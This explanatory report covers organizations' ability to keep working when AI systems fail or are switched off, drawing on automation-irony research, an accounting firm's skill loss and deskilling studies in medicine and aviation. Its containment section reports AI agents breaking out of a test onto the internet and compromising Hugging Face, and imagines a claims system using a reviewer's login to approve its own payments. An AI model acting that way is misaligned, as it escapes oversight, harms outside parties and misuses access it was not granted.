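# Keeping the ability to operate without AI: what human fallback costs, why it is cut, and how it can be preserved

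## What does it mean to be able to operate without AI?

Fallback capability is an organization's demonstrated ability to keep a defined level of service going, for a defined time, without the AI system that normally does the work. The concern is older than AI. Airlines expect pilots to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnects, and engineers have argued for decades about what a plant's control-room operators should still be able to do. The same question now arises in offices, where AI systems answer customers, write software and score loan applications. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of firms that adopt steadily improving AI, identifies three situations in which a person must work unaided: the system's output is wrong, the case lies outside its competence, or the system is unavailable.

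The word "demonstrated" matters because a fallback can exist only on paper. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts real fallback, which staff have drilled and managers have watched, with a fake kind that "tends to live in slide decks and risk registers". In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on British financial firms, Shelby (2026) argues that a fallback is not a control if the firm has documented it but not resourced it, and calls it fictional if the firm has let the old manual process deteriorate.

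### The parts of a fallback

An imaginary home insurer receives 1,000 claims a week. For nearly all of them, an AI system reads the file, compares it with the policy and settles the claim. A team of eight people decides the other 20 from scratch and spends the rest of its time checking samples of the system's decisions. *Engagement* is the share of the work AI could do that an organization still gives to people, and here it is 2 percent. If the system goes down, the insurer wants the team to handle 150 claims a week for three weeks, covering fires, burst pipes and homes that families cannot live in. Handling these claims is the *minimum service*, the reduced set of tasks that cannot wait.

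The team first needs people who can assess claims by hand. Five of the eight did this for years before the system came, at about 40 claims a week each. At that rate they could handle 200 a week, which would be more than enough. But suppose lack of practice has slowed them to 25 each. This is *skill erosion*, the loss of a skill a person once had, and it would cut their total to 125, which is too few. The other three joined later and have only ever checked the system's output. They are an example of *never-skilling*, in which newcomers fail to acquire a skill because AI did the work they would have learned from. The team's *reserve*, the stock of usable human skill available when the AI goes, would therefore be 125 claims a week.

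Headcount matters separately from skill. Five reviewers in perfect practice would meet the target, and three would not.

They also need tools and information that work without the AI. The forum post uses the example of a petrochemical plant, where operators who lose the AI layer keep their control displays, hardwired alarms and shutdown procedures but lose the suggested settings and the software that sorts alarms by urgency. The insurer's team would need the policy wording, the repair price lists and a payment screen that opens without the AI. If the team has stopped storing original documents because the AI's summaries were convenient, even skilled staff will have no documents to work from.

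Somebody must also have the authority to switch to working without the AI. The post recommends that the operator at the console be free to declare an AI emergency when set triggers occur, without waiting for a distant AI team, and that the shift supervisor decide how long the AI stays off. At the insurer, the team leader might have to make the switch on a Friday evening when no director is answering the phone.

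The last part is a rehearsed procedure. An *AI-off drill* is an exercise in which staff run real or simulated operations with the AI disabled. A *practice floor* is the minimum amount of recent unaided work a person must have done to act as fallback; the insurer might set it at ten claims a month. The forum post proposes an overall test of whether the institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. In its invented example, plant staff expect to stabilize a distillation column by hand in 15 to 30 minutes and find that it takes much longer. A junior operator realizes that their only experience of running the column without the optimizer comes from training slides. The example is not data, but the insurer's three newcomers are in the same position as that operator.

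### Oversight and shutdown

*Human oversight* means checking an AI system while it runs. The insurer's reviewers do this all week, and they may do it well yet be unable to decide 150 claims on their own. Written oversight frameworks tend to ignore this difference. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, they define roles and processes and assume that the overseers are capable. Shelby finds the same split between two families of regulation. One, which includes the EU's AI Act, covers whether a system is accurate, fair and properly supervised, while the other covers whether a service survives when something breaks. A firm can comply fully with the first while depending on a single outside model and having no rehearsed way to operate without it.

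*Safe shutdown* means stopping work without causing harm. Chemical plants have automatic safety systems that respond to pressure, temperature or gas and bring a unit to a safe state within seconds to tens of seconds, with no AI involved. These systems protect the plant but do not keep it producing. The insurer can stop even more easily, since no one is harmed in the first minute without payments. By the second week, however, some of its customers are paying for hotel rooms they cannot afford. For work of this kind, shutdown gives people time to fix the problem, but the harm grows each day.

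### Four events that call on the fallback

In an **outage**, the service stops responding. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the measurement company Ookla counted six days of major disruption at leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. A day qualified when user reports exceeded ten times a service's normal volume, so the count reflects complaints, not hours lost. Most such interruptions would leave the claims team with little more than a queue. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that on 3 September 2026 all three companies' services went down within an hour and a half of one another and recovered within two to three hours. xAI's trouble began with a failure at a SpaceX data center. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, and some observers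 guessed that displaced users then overloaded OpenAI. If they were right, this was a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause disables both a system and its backup. The possibility of such failures makes a second AI supplier an uncertain fallback.

**Withdrawal.** A supplier or a government takes the system away. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer, because it had no reliable way to sort users by nationality. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days later. The insurer's three-week target would have covered that gap.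 Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers who could switch models had an easier option than working without AI, though a broader order would have removed it.

In a **silent failure**, an AI system makes errors or gets worse without raising an alarm, so nobody knows that people should take over. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model whose owner starts serving a new group of customers. The model still scores every application on time and every availability indicator stays green, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. People step in only once someone notices the problem, and they can then face more work than after an outage. Suppose the insurer discovers in June that its system has misread water-damage claims since March. If one claim in ten involves water, the team has to redo about 1,300 old decisions while new claims keep arriving. At its present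 rate of 125 a week, the old decisions alone would take more than ten weeks.

**Containment** is when the organization itself restricts or switches off an AI system that is misbehaving or that it no longer trusts. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an internal test onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. In a smaller case at the insurer, an auditor might find that the claims system has been using a reviewer's login to approve its own payments. The service would still be running, the supplier would have no complaints and claims would still be paid on time.

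### Why containment makes fallback a safety matter

An outage or a government order removes the system whether or not the insurer is ready, but containment happens only if someone decides to switch the system off. That decision means a few weeks of slow service if the insurer has a practiced team, and no claims paid at all if it doesn't. Because the first signs of misbehavior are usually ambiguous, an insurer without such a team will always have a respectable argument for gathering a little more evidence first.

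*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that an organization may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it while its effective control weakens, because the lack of a workable alternative makes intervention harder and harder. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, and it names independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make interruption easier. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists a slow loss of human power through growing dependence on AI among the forms of loss of control that researchers worry about, alongside the more familiar sudden breakout.

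Rules on stopping AI mostly concern the mechanism for switching it off. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or something similar. Perez objects that a button is only a device, and that stopping AI is an institutional practice that has to settle who may stop what and on what evidence. Fallback capability also requires people who can do the work once the AI has stopped. Many organizations are not yet prepared even to stop it. In a poll of more than 3,400 practitioners by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. According to ISACA, only 12 percent reported a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. Even an organization with such a process could have nobody able to do the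 work afterwards.

The argument that dependence on AI makes organizations hesitate is based on their incentives. It seems strong to me, but how long dependent organizations actually delay is a separate, empirical question.

### Bainbridge's argument

The explanation for why people lose this ability is more than forty years old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on industrial process control with examples from the cockpit, set it out so compactly that later writers still start there. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people expected. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes it as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

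Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who only watches for long enough may become inexperienced again. Worse, when the readings look odd, he cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or his last adjustment was clumsy.

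The ability to diagnose problems fades too. People retrieve knowledge readily when they use it often, and they build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. An operator who has been controlling the plant also has a current picture of its state, which someone called in by an alarm has no time to form. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process.

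By the time the alarm sounds, something has already gone wrong. Taking over then requires unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation leaves them with less skill and a heavier workload. The operator cannot make up for this by watching carefully. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens.

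Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day. They were "riding on their skills", which she thought later generations could not be expected to have. She reports this as a concern, not a finding. It matters most for anyone judging a fallback early, because a first AI-off drill at the insurer tests the five veterans and provides little evidence about the team that will exist when they retire.

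The points about memory and understanding carry over from a refinery to a claims office, but the point about the fine timing of control actions does not. A reviewer with a difficult file has an afternoon, where a pilot may have seconds, and Bainbridge herself concludes that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. She also grants that a process should shut down automatically where shutdown is simple and cheap. But a reviewer who has not weighed a suspicious repair estimate for two years is relying on knowledge that has had that long to fade, and switching the AI off does not restore it. *AI Debris* (2026), which deals with what failed AI systems leave behind, observes that organizations often expect human capability to return by itself once the system is gone, and may instead find themselves short of skilled staff and of confidence in their own judgment. *The ironies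 of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that rely heavily on technology and found that the ironies remained even though speed and reliability had improved.

Bainbridge's paper describes a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with skill, since a skilled operator knows he can take over. The anecdote bears on containment because people who know they can take over do not need much persuading to turn the automation off.

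Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training people. The insurer is certain to pay every year for staff to handle claims that the system would have settled in seconds. It benefits only if the system fails, which might never happen, and customers notice nothing if the fallback works. *Managing the Human Fallback* describes a tradeoff between present output, which falls when people stay engaged in the work, and future skill, which erodes when they don't. Shelby gives the example of a firm with an AI assistant for customers and a staffed contact center behind it, where the assistant failing is less of a danger than the temptation to cut the center below the size the fallback needs. The firm would see the savings in that year's accounts but wouldn't see the lost capability until the assistant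 stopped working.

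## What happened when organizations lost a system they relied on?

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm switched off a program that had worked almost perfectly for years, and its accountants found that they could no longer do the work it had done. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described what followed. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews and a theory of how the accountants had lost the skill.

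### The accountants and the missing depreciation

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps other companies' books. Part of that work concerns fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles, which a company owns for years and writes down a little each year. Finnish rules allow the write-down in a company's accounts to differ from the one on its tax return, so someone has to track the difference. Otherwise it grows each year until it is very hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on the figures, and accountants learn the job mainly by doing it.

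The program, FAMSyst, was introduced in 2008 according to the later paper and in 2005 according to the earlier one. An accountant entered an asset's cost and depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated both sets of figures and printed a report laid out like the tax office's own form. Its maker updated it when the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask, which one accountant pasted into her replies. FAMSyst was specialized accounting software, very different from today's language models, and it made almost no mistakes. The tax office had routinely sent queries but now sent almost none.

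As a precaution, AccComp appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others about changes in the law. The firm encouraged the other accountants to take outside courses but did not require it, and it never tested their skills. One of them recalled tuning out during the internal sessions because the software would already include the new rules. FAMSyst could also display the logic behind its figures, but the accountants rarely opened these explanations.

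Managers removed FAMSyst while it still worked well because they wanted one standard platform for the whole firm. The new platform had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants had a chance to name the features they needed, but they did not know everything FAMSyst had been doing, so they could not ask for all of it. The planners of the new system left out one item as a luxury, which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences. The key user, who disliked the decision, left soon afterwards.

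For months the work in Excel seemed normal. Then clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences, because nobody knew the work included that step. According to the first paper, the gap lasted two years, though one accountant remembered noticing it after one. A client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. The firm had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's maker, who traced the missing entries and produced correct reports. One accountant believed that AccComp would otherwise have faced sanctions.

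The home insurer's reviewers, standing in for the AI system, failed without noticing. They could settle their 125 claims a week, feel pleased with the pace, and never run the check for duplicate claims that the system had always performed in the background. Fallback plans tend to assume that staff will at least know which tasks they cannot do.

Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, had known the manual method but lost her skill at it, a case of skill erosion. A colleague had only ever done the work with FAMSyst and never developed the manual skill, a case of never-skilling. Carol, who ran the accounting center, was still highly proficient. When she asked one of the accountants where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

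AccComp first lacked the skill to do the work without the system, and then the staff time. An accountant who had handled fixed assets alongside her other work now spent most of her time on them and resented it. But no lives depended on a quick answer, so the firm could learn slowly.

The accountants could still open old client files in an offline copy of FAMSyst, so they exported its forms to Excel and worked backwards from the results to the rules. They read the manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent people to Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time managers made attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly recovering. A firm that loses a hosted AI model may keep some of the model's past answers, but unlike these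 accountants, it has no offline copy to consult.

Neither paper estimates what the episode cost, and neither treats it as a simple argument for manual work. The team's manager called the period excruciating but was glad that people understood the figures again. He still favored automation because profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wondered what the recovered skill was worth if the whole trade was automating. AccComp rebuilt some automation for the repetitive parts and insisted that the know-how stay within the team.

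The evidence comes from the recollections of a few people, only four of whom had experienced the loss first-hand, and nobody had measured their skill before or after. The researchers found the case by accident, when they were asking about automation in general and three accountants mentioned that they were struggling. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues observe that firms are reluctant to disclose such problems, which suggests that there are more cases than the literature contains. But firms that switched off a program and carried on without trouble would also have given the researchers nothing to study. Because both kinds of case go unreported, AccComp's experience does not show how often losing a system causes such problems.

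### How the skill went without anyone noticing

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained the loss with a diagram of causes that feed back on one another. They started from a pattern that systems theorists call "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy for a symptom weakens the slower cure, as when a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly. At AccComp, the symptom was the tedium of fixed-asset accounting.

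An accountant could reduce the burden of the work in two ways. She could do it attentively and get better at it, which eased the burden but took time, or she could hand it to FAMSyst and feel relief at once. The paper calls these the mindfulness loop and the reliance loop. Both are balancing loops, meaning that each brings the burden back down, and in principle a firm can run both together.

The trouble starts with a side effect. Software that never seems to fail breeds complacency, and complacent people pay less attention. The authors divide that attention into three parts:

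- *Activity awareness* is knowing which steps the process involves and following them as they happen. AccComp's accountants stopped thinking about what went on behind the screen.
- *Competence maintenance* is keeping one's own knowledge current. They let the vendor follow the tax law for them.
- *Output assessment* is checking a result before it goes out. They sent reports to the tax agency unexamined, although they were legally responsible for them.

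As people pay less attention to a task, they lose skill at it, and the task becomes harder to do by hand. This gives them another reason to rely on the software, which further reduces their attention and skill.

A second reinforcing loop involved management. Relying on FAMSyst saved time, and the firm performed better. Managers saw rising efficiency and no errors, so they had no business reason to enforce training, and without enforcement the accountants paid even less attention. Neither loop worsened the firm's measured results while the software worked. The team's manager said afterwards that nobody had recognized that skills might erode, because all was well as long as they had FAMSyst.

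According to the study, FAMSyst's explanation features may have partly made accountants less attentive, contrary to the common hope that AI systems that explain themselves will keep their users sharp. Accountants felt reassured that they could read an explanation if they ever needed one, so they relied on the program more comfortably without reading any. The features could have supported attention if people had used them.

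The diagram is useful to managers because it includes behavior they can check. Skill is hard to observe, but a manager can find out whether anyone has queried a report this month, and the paper suggests treating such lapses as warning signs. The evidence for the diagram's causal explanation is limited. The researchers built the explanation from this one case, so it naturally fits the case. Practicing accountants found it relevant and understandable, but that doesn't test whether complacency caused the loss.

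Disuse alone might have been enough to erode the accountants' skill. An accountant who read every FAMSyst report carefully for seven years would have caught an occasional odd figure and would probably have known that depreciation differences needed allocating, but she would not have calculated one herself. The paper's model does not separate doing a task from supervising it, because its idea of attentive work covers both. If Bainbridge was right that people understand a process by acting on it, telling reviewers to pay closer attention will preserve only some of the skill.

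### What outages and bans did to output

AccComp chose when to lose its system, but customers of AI companies usually don't. On 2 June 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI system, failed for nearly six hours. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), a log of Anthropic's status notices, times the failure from 06:04 to 11:49 UTC, and IsDown (2026), a similar service, gives the same hours. The failure lasted from about eight in the morning until early afternoon in Paris, but it was over before eight in New York, so most American offices missed it.

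Mint's *Anthropic's Claude hit by major outage affecting chat, API and developer tools* describes a partial outage that affected the chat service, the programming tool Claude Code and the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Reports on the complaint-tracking site Downdetector rose from one to more than 230. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, says that in such a failure programmers lose their assistant, the bots that sort customer requests stop working, waiting times rise, and data processing that depends on the model stops. It gives no measurements and no examples from named companies. It mentions programmers slowing by 50 percent, but only as a hypothetical that ought to worry a manager.

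An even larger figure circulated after an outage on 24 February. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* quotes a startup founder's post claiming this drop, but he was joking. He then said he had just realized that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months.

Complaint counts such as Ookla's do not measure how much work went undone, and neither do the reports of the simultaneous outage on 3 September. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on the ChatGPT outage of December 2024, studies Reddit posts about it. Those posts do not measure undone work either, and teams that got on with something else had little reason to post. A morning's outage mostly causes delay, because much office work can wait until after lunch. People who wait do not find out whether they can still do the work without AI.

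The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5, which began ten days after the June outage, was long enough to measure its effect on output. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used an older model, Opus 4.8, and never Fable 5. It measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that the project accepted within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. The programmers also did not slow down during the suspension. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day each before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended.

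The programmers still had AI help during the suspension, when about three-quarters of their pull requests named Opus 4.8, so this result doesn't show how well they would have worked alone. Fable 5 had also been on the market for only three days before it was suspended, too short a time for anyone's skills to fade. Acceptance is also a lenient measure. In the two weeks before Fable 5's release, projects had already accepted more than nine in ten of these programmers' requests, and in a sample that Hua examined, authors had approved 95 percent of the accepted changes themselves. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that losing the best model does little harm while the second-best remains available. When Fable 5 came back, only 27 percent of the group's pull requests named it.

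A much smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, covers the loss of every model at once. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. They worked more slowly and had underestimated how much longer tasks would take. An English tutor adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. Others accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English, or put tasks off until the study ended. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could.

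Six of the ten participants were students, all but one were under 30, and everyone knew when they would get the models back. They could reasonably postpone a task for four days, but not for four months. They also reported benefits, including a clearer understanding of their work and a stronger sense that it was their own. Some asked colleagues for help, which they had come to see as imposing on them, and found the answers better than the model's.

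Oh and colleagues argue that the gaps should not count as skill degradation, because people had organized their work around instant assistance, as they might around a car, and struggled when it was removed. This explanation fits the slow web searches better than the coding assignment. It also suggests a cheaper remedy, since a team that has only arranged its day around AI needs a different routine and some slack, not the training required by a team that cannot code.

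At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Many users seem to have got around the block in the meantime by routing their traffic through other countries.

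When Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) examined the ban again in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, they found a much smaller effect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that their study of 36,000 GitHub users found no overall change among experienced programmers, slight delays in simple tasks such as debugging, and more and better work from less experienced programmers. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), who studied the same ban in *Beyond Code*, point out one exception in the 2024 findings, a notable drop in the number of closed issues (bugs and requests that a project has dealt with).

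The improvement among beginners is the most surprising result, and it may mean that the ChatGPT of 2023 was misleading them. If so, it would be weak evidence about the effects of losing the far better systems of 2026. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time of the ban, and GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, kept working throughout. Like the suspension of Fable 5, the ban took a new tool from people who had learned their trade without it and had another tool available. The work did go wrong at AccComp, where the accountants had depended on one program for seven years or more and had no substitute.

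### Falling back on paper

Two cyberattacks came closer to that situation in speed and scale, though neither involved AI. On 19 March 2019, ransomware, software that locks data until the owner pays, spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay and switched to manual operation where it could. Its smelters kept running with extra labor. The plants that press aluminum into parts for customers were harder to keep running because their orders and production data were on the computers. Within about a week, most of that business was back to 70 or 80 percent of normal output, but the unit that makes building components was producing almost nothing.

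At some Hydro sites, retired workers came back to show their successors how to run the lines manually. Hydro had lost some of these skills from its workforce, but the retirees who had them were alive, nearby and willing to help. That depends on luck and on how recently a company automated. Hydro was also short of labor and information. The company estimated the financial damage at several hundred million Norwegian kroner.

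The University of Vermont Medical Center lost access to its electronic patient records in an attack in October 2020 and worked without them for about four weeks. Staff switched to paper charts, a fallback that hospitals plan for, but the charts did not include patients' earlier treatment. The hospital had to postpone chemotherapy for some cancer patients, and nurses tried to reconstruct treatment plans from memory. About 300 employees could not do their usual jobs, and the hospital reassigned or furloughed them. The hospital estimated that the attack cost more than 50 million dollars.

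The hospital's nurses gave chemotherapy every week and still knew how to do it after the attack, but they had lost access to patient records. AccComp's accountants still had years of client files but no clear idea of what to do with the numbers. They eventually regained that skill through courses and practice. Training would have done little for a nurse who needed to know which dose a patient had received in September. The hospital needed a recent copy of its records that the attackers could not reach.

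## How fast do unused skills fade, and who never learns them?

The cases of the Vermont nurses and AccComp's accountants don't show how fast skills fade, because nobody had tested these people before they lost their systems.

To measure how fast skills fade, researchers have to observe the same people working without AI before and after they come to rely on it. Beginners have no earlier skill level to compare against, so to study never-skilling, researchers have to compare beginners who learned with AI to beginners who learned without it. The closest observation of skill loss with AI use comes from medicine.

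### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of endoscopists' work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems now help by marking suspicious tissue on the screen.

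Four Polish centers installed such a system in late 2021. It switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors had help on some days and none on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

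A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from other changes that happened at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that doctors might also have found less because they were busier or more tired. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would be the obvious way to check whether doctors were rushing.

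The two groups of patients also differed in age and sex. The effect remained after adjusting for both, but the records lacked the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients. The study also did not follow a set of centers without AI over the same months, which would have shown how much of the drop had other causes.

Chance may have contributed too. The center with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, fell the most, by about 12 points, and the researchers acknowledge that an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by an ordinary one. About two-thirds of the overall drop came from the five female endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance.

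Even if the AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of practice could lose it in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards over-reliance as the explanation, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for a mark may search less thoroughly without AI, but still know how to search.

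In a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a third explanation, which they call skill reallocation. They suggest that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practice that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They argue that this does no harm as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This shift may well be good for the patient while the AI runs, but it is less reassuring for a fallback, because the doctor has to do the neglected part when the AI is off. In their published reply, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

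### A trial that found no loss

In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published the closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across, judged by eye, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

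| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. That is evidence against fast and lasting erosion, though it is weaker than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a small gain to a fall of about five percentage points, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI had not helped these doctors much, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it. If they did not rely on it, losing it would have had little effect on their performance.

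The two studies also measured performance at different times. The Polish doctors worked without AI on days scattered among days with it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it permanently, and most of them performed around 100 examinations or more in the last phase, so a slump in the first week or two would not have shown in the average. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the Polish effect may be temporary. That would help a hospital during a long interruption but not much during a short one, because when AI fails suddenly, the staff, like the Polish doctors, are still used to working with it and were expecting its help that day.

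The missed growths may have been small. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 millimeters. Both results could be right if doctors stopped noticing only the smallest growths.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study in which detection without AI held steady over three years, but doctors may improve for other reasons in that time and mask a loss. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel-cancer prevention, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, grades the Polish finding as a "signal", a label for results that rest on a single study or a design open to confounding. On this evidence, a hospital should expect that unaided detection might drop within months of adopting AI, but it has no good reason yet to assume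 that the drop is permanent.

### What pilots lose first

Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* summarizes simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014) on airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills held up better than the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and what has to happen next.

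Arthur and colleagues (1998) found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of studies of unused skills. According to the same summary, skill at cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy fades faster than skill at physical ones. This is a problem for offices, where hardly any of the work is physical. Judging whether a repair estimate is plausible, or remembering which exclusion applies to a flooded cellar, is the kind of skill that fades sooner.

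In *Flying the needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach, in which the pilot follows the instruments down to the runway by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked manual handling to recent flying. These are correlations, and pilots who enjoy flying by hand may do it both more often and better. Still, they are a reason for the insurer to be cautious about measuring its reserve of reviewers by years of service. A reviewer with 20 years' experience who last decided a claim alone in 2023 may be less useful in an outage than a colleague with four years' experience who decided ten last month.

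None of this shows how quickly skills will fade in a particular job. How long a skill lasts depends on how well the person learned it, how complicated the task is and whether they have refreshed it since, so a figure for pilots is a poor guide to loan officers.

Economists who model skill loss therefore have to choose a rate. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models how AI changes a firm's mix of junior and senior staff. It assumes that skill grows with unaided practice and shrinks as a person hands work to AI. Someone who hands over everything loses skill at 20 percent a year, which would halve it in about three and a half years. That rate is also an assumption, chosen from between two illustrative values in an earlier model by Caosun and Aral (2026).

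The Polish detection rate fell much faster than this rule predicts, though Catrinescu presents the result as a real-world example of it. The Polish doctors had AI in about half their examinations during the second period. By the model's rule, people who hand over half their work lose less than 3 percent of their skill in three months, whereas the doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. The comparison is rough because a detection rate measures skill only indirectly, but a fall that steep looks more like changed habits, a heavier workload or chance than gradual forgetting. Catrinescu concedes that the study does not show whether the doctors lost skill or changed their behavior in a way that would reverse once they realized they were responsible for a missed growth.

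### Beginners who had the answer at hand

Some of the evidence for never-skilling comes from random assignment, which the Polish study lacked. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), described by Catrinescu, nearly 1,000 high-school students practiced with or without an AI system, then all took an exam without one. Students with unrestricted access to the AI did 48 percent better than the control group on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on the exam.

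A third group used the same underlying model, but their version withheld solutions and prompted students to work through the problems themselves. Their practice results rose by 127 percent, and their exam results did not suffer. The difference between the two AI groups was therefore whether students still had to solve the problems. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both groups were well ahead.

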